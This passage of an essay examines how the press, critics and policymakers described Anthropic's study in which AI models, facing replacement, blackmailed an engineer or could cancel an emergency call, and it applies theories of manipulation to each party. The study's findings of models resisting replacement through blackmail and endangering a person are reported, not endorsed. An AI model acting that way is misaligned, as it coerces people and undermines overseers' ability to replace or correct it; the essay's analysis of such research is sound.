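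Writers can preserve caveats when they choose to, though critics can reply that headlines leave them out. The first reports appeared in May 2025, about a month before the full study, when Anthropic mentioned an earlier version of the test in its safety report on Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, didn't mention a test in its headline but did in the summary underneath. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), published the same day, included the most important caveat, "in simulations", in its headline. Willison also quoted the study's warning about the "Chekhov's gun" effect on his blog.

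Longer accounts can lose them too. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) described the study for readers of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The title refers to another of Anthropic's scenarios, in which an executive is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen and the model can cancel the call for help. Anthropic had called this scenario more extreme and artificial than the others. Salib waits until near the end to explain some of the limitations, including that the researchers had restricted the models' options. He then adds that "in the real world, scenarios like this arise frequently". Companies often replace one AI model with another, but seldom in a way that leaves the old one no option except a crime.

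Salib also writes that blackmail was "nearly ubiquitous", because even the best-behaved of five models used it 79 per cent of the time. The chart at the top of Anthropic's study shows only those five. A later chart shows all 16 models, four of which used blackmail in 15 per cent of runs or fewer. Anthropic's caption directs readers to the full results, but someone who stopped at the first chart would get the wrong impression because of the models Anthropic chose to show there.

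Even a well-informed reporter can pass on a mistake. In Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), Lewis-Kraus said that an outside critic had recreated the scenario under much more realistic conditions and found just as much blackmail. He seems to mean the rewritten version, in which Opus 4 often resisted its replacement but almost never used blackmail. A listener would have concluded that realism made no difference.

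These few examples weren't picked at random, so they don't show how often people drop the caveats. But given them, anyone who described the exercise to policymakers after May 2025 should have known how easily people misunderstand it.

Critics add that Anthropic gains from the headlines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, talks about a "race to the top", in which a company shows that its systems are safer and customers push its competitors to follow. A company with this strategy has a commercial interest in looking unusually candid about danger. But as Lewis-Kraus points out, the result could also cost Anthropic money, since it wants businesses to buy Claude and let it read their email. It is unclear which effect is larger. Profiting from a result doesn't make a company a manipulator, but it does give the company less reason to correct people who exaggerate the result in ways that help it,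 so others have more reason to check whether it corrects them.

The published study is not manipulation on the hidden-influence theory or by Noggle's test. Anthropic disclosed how it built the scenario, and the researchers who wanted policymakers to worry apparently thought the worry was justified. The case is less clear on Klenk's theory, because the researcher's remark suggests the team wanted a result that would have an impact. But if impact had been the only aim, the team would have had little reason to run a control condition or publish results from models that seldom or never used blackmail. Those results make the story less dramatic and tell readers more about what causes the behaviour.

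The meetings with policymakers are harder to judge, because the remark doesn't show what anyone told them. If the policymakers heard about the search and the caveats, they got the full briefing. If they heard only about the threat and the affair, they got something closer to the bare transcript, or to the expected misreading if the speaker described the result as the press had. The researcher's wish for a visceral result fits all three cases.

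### Calling it a marketing stunt

People who dismiss such demonstrations are also trying to influence what others believe, so the same tests apply to them. Lewis-Kraus told Fresh Air that some people responded to the blackmail result by insisting that it hadn't happened and that it was all a marketing ploy. He thought they had good reasons to distrust AI companies, but the experiment did happen.

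Suppose a lobbyist who opposes the campaigner's bill tells the same legislator that a company wrote a pulp thriller, cast its own product as the villain and enjoyed the publicity. This is vivid, and each part has some truth in it. If he also described the results for other companies' models and for the control condition, he would be giving his version of the full briefing, and the legislator could weigh the company's motives against the results.

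If the lobbyist stops at the joke because it always gets a laugh, he is as indifferent to reasons as the campaigner with her bare transcript. If he knows the legislator will conclude that the researchers typed the threats themselves, and is counting on it, he is manipulating the legislator according to three of the four theories. If he says outright that they typed the threats, he is lying. A lobbyist who sincerely believes that the researchers faked everything is, like the sincere missionary, not a manipulator by Noggle's test. But he is still wrong, and he could have found that out by looking at the published code.

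Ridicule deserves particular suspicion because it works equally well against true and false warnings. A legislator who drops the subject to avoid looking gullible has learned nothing about AI. Telling him that a company profits from its results is more useful, because it gives him a reason to look for tests by people who don't. But the company's profit isn't evidence that the results are false, and he should also ask who pays the lobbyist.

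Critics have better arguments, such as comparing the model to an actor playing a gangster. According to Lewis-Kraus, the company accepts that the model was following the conventions of a thriller, but doesn't think this makes the behaviour harmless. The legislator can look into this without first deciding whom to trust, by asking what models do when researchers make the scenario more ordinary and what a model could do with access to email.
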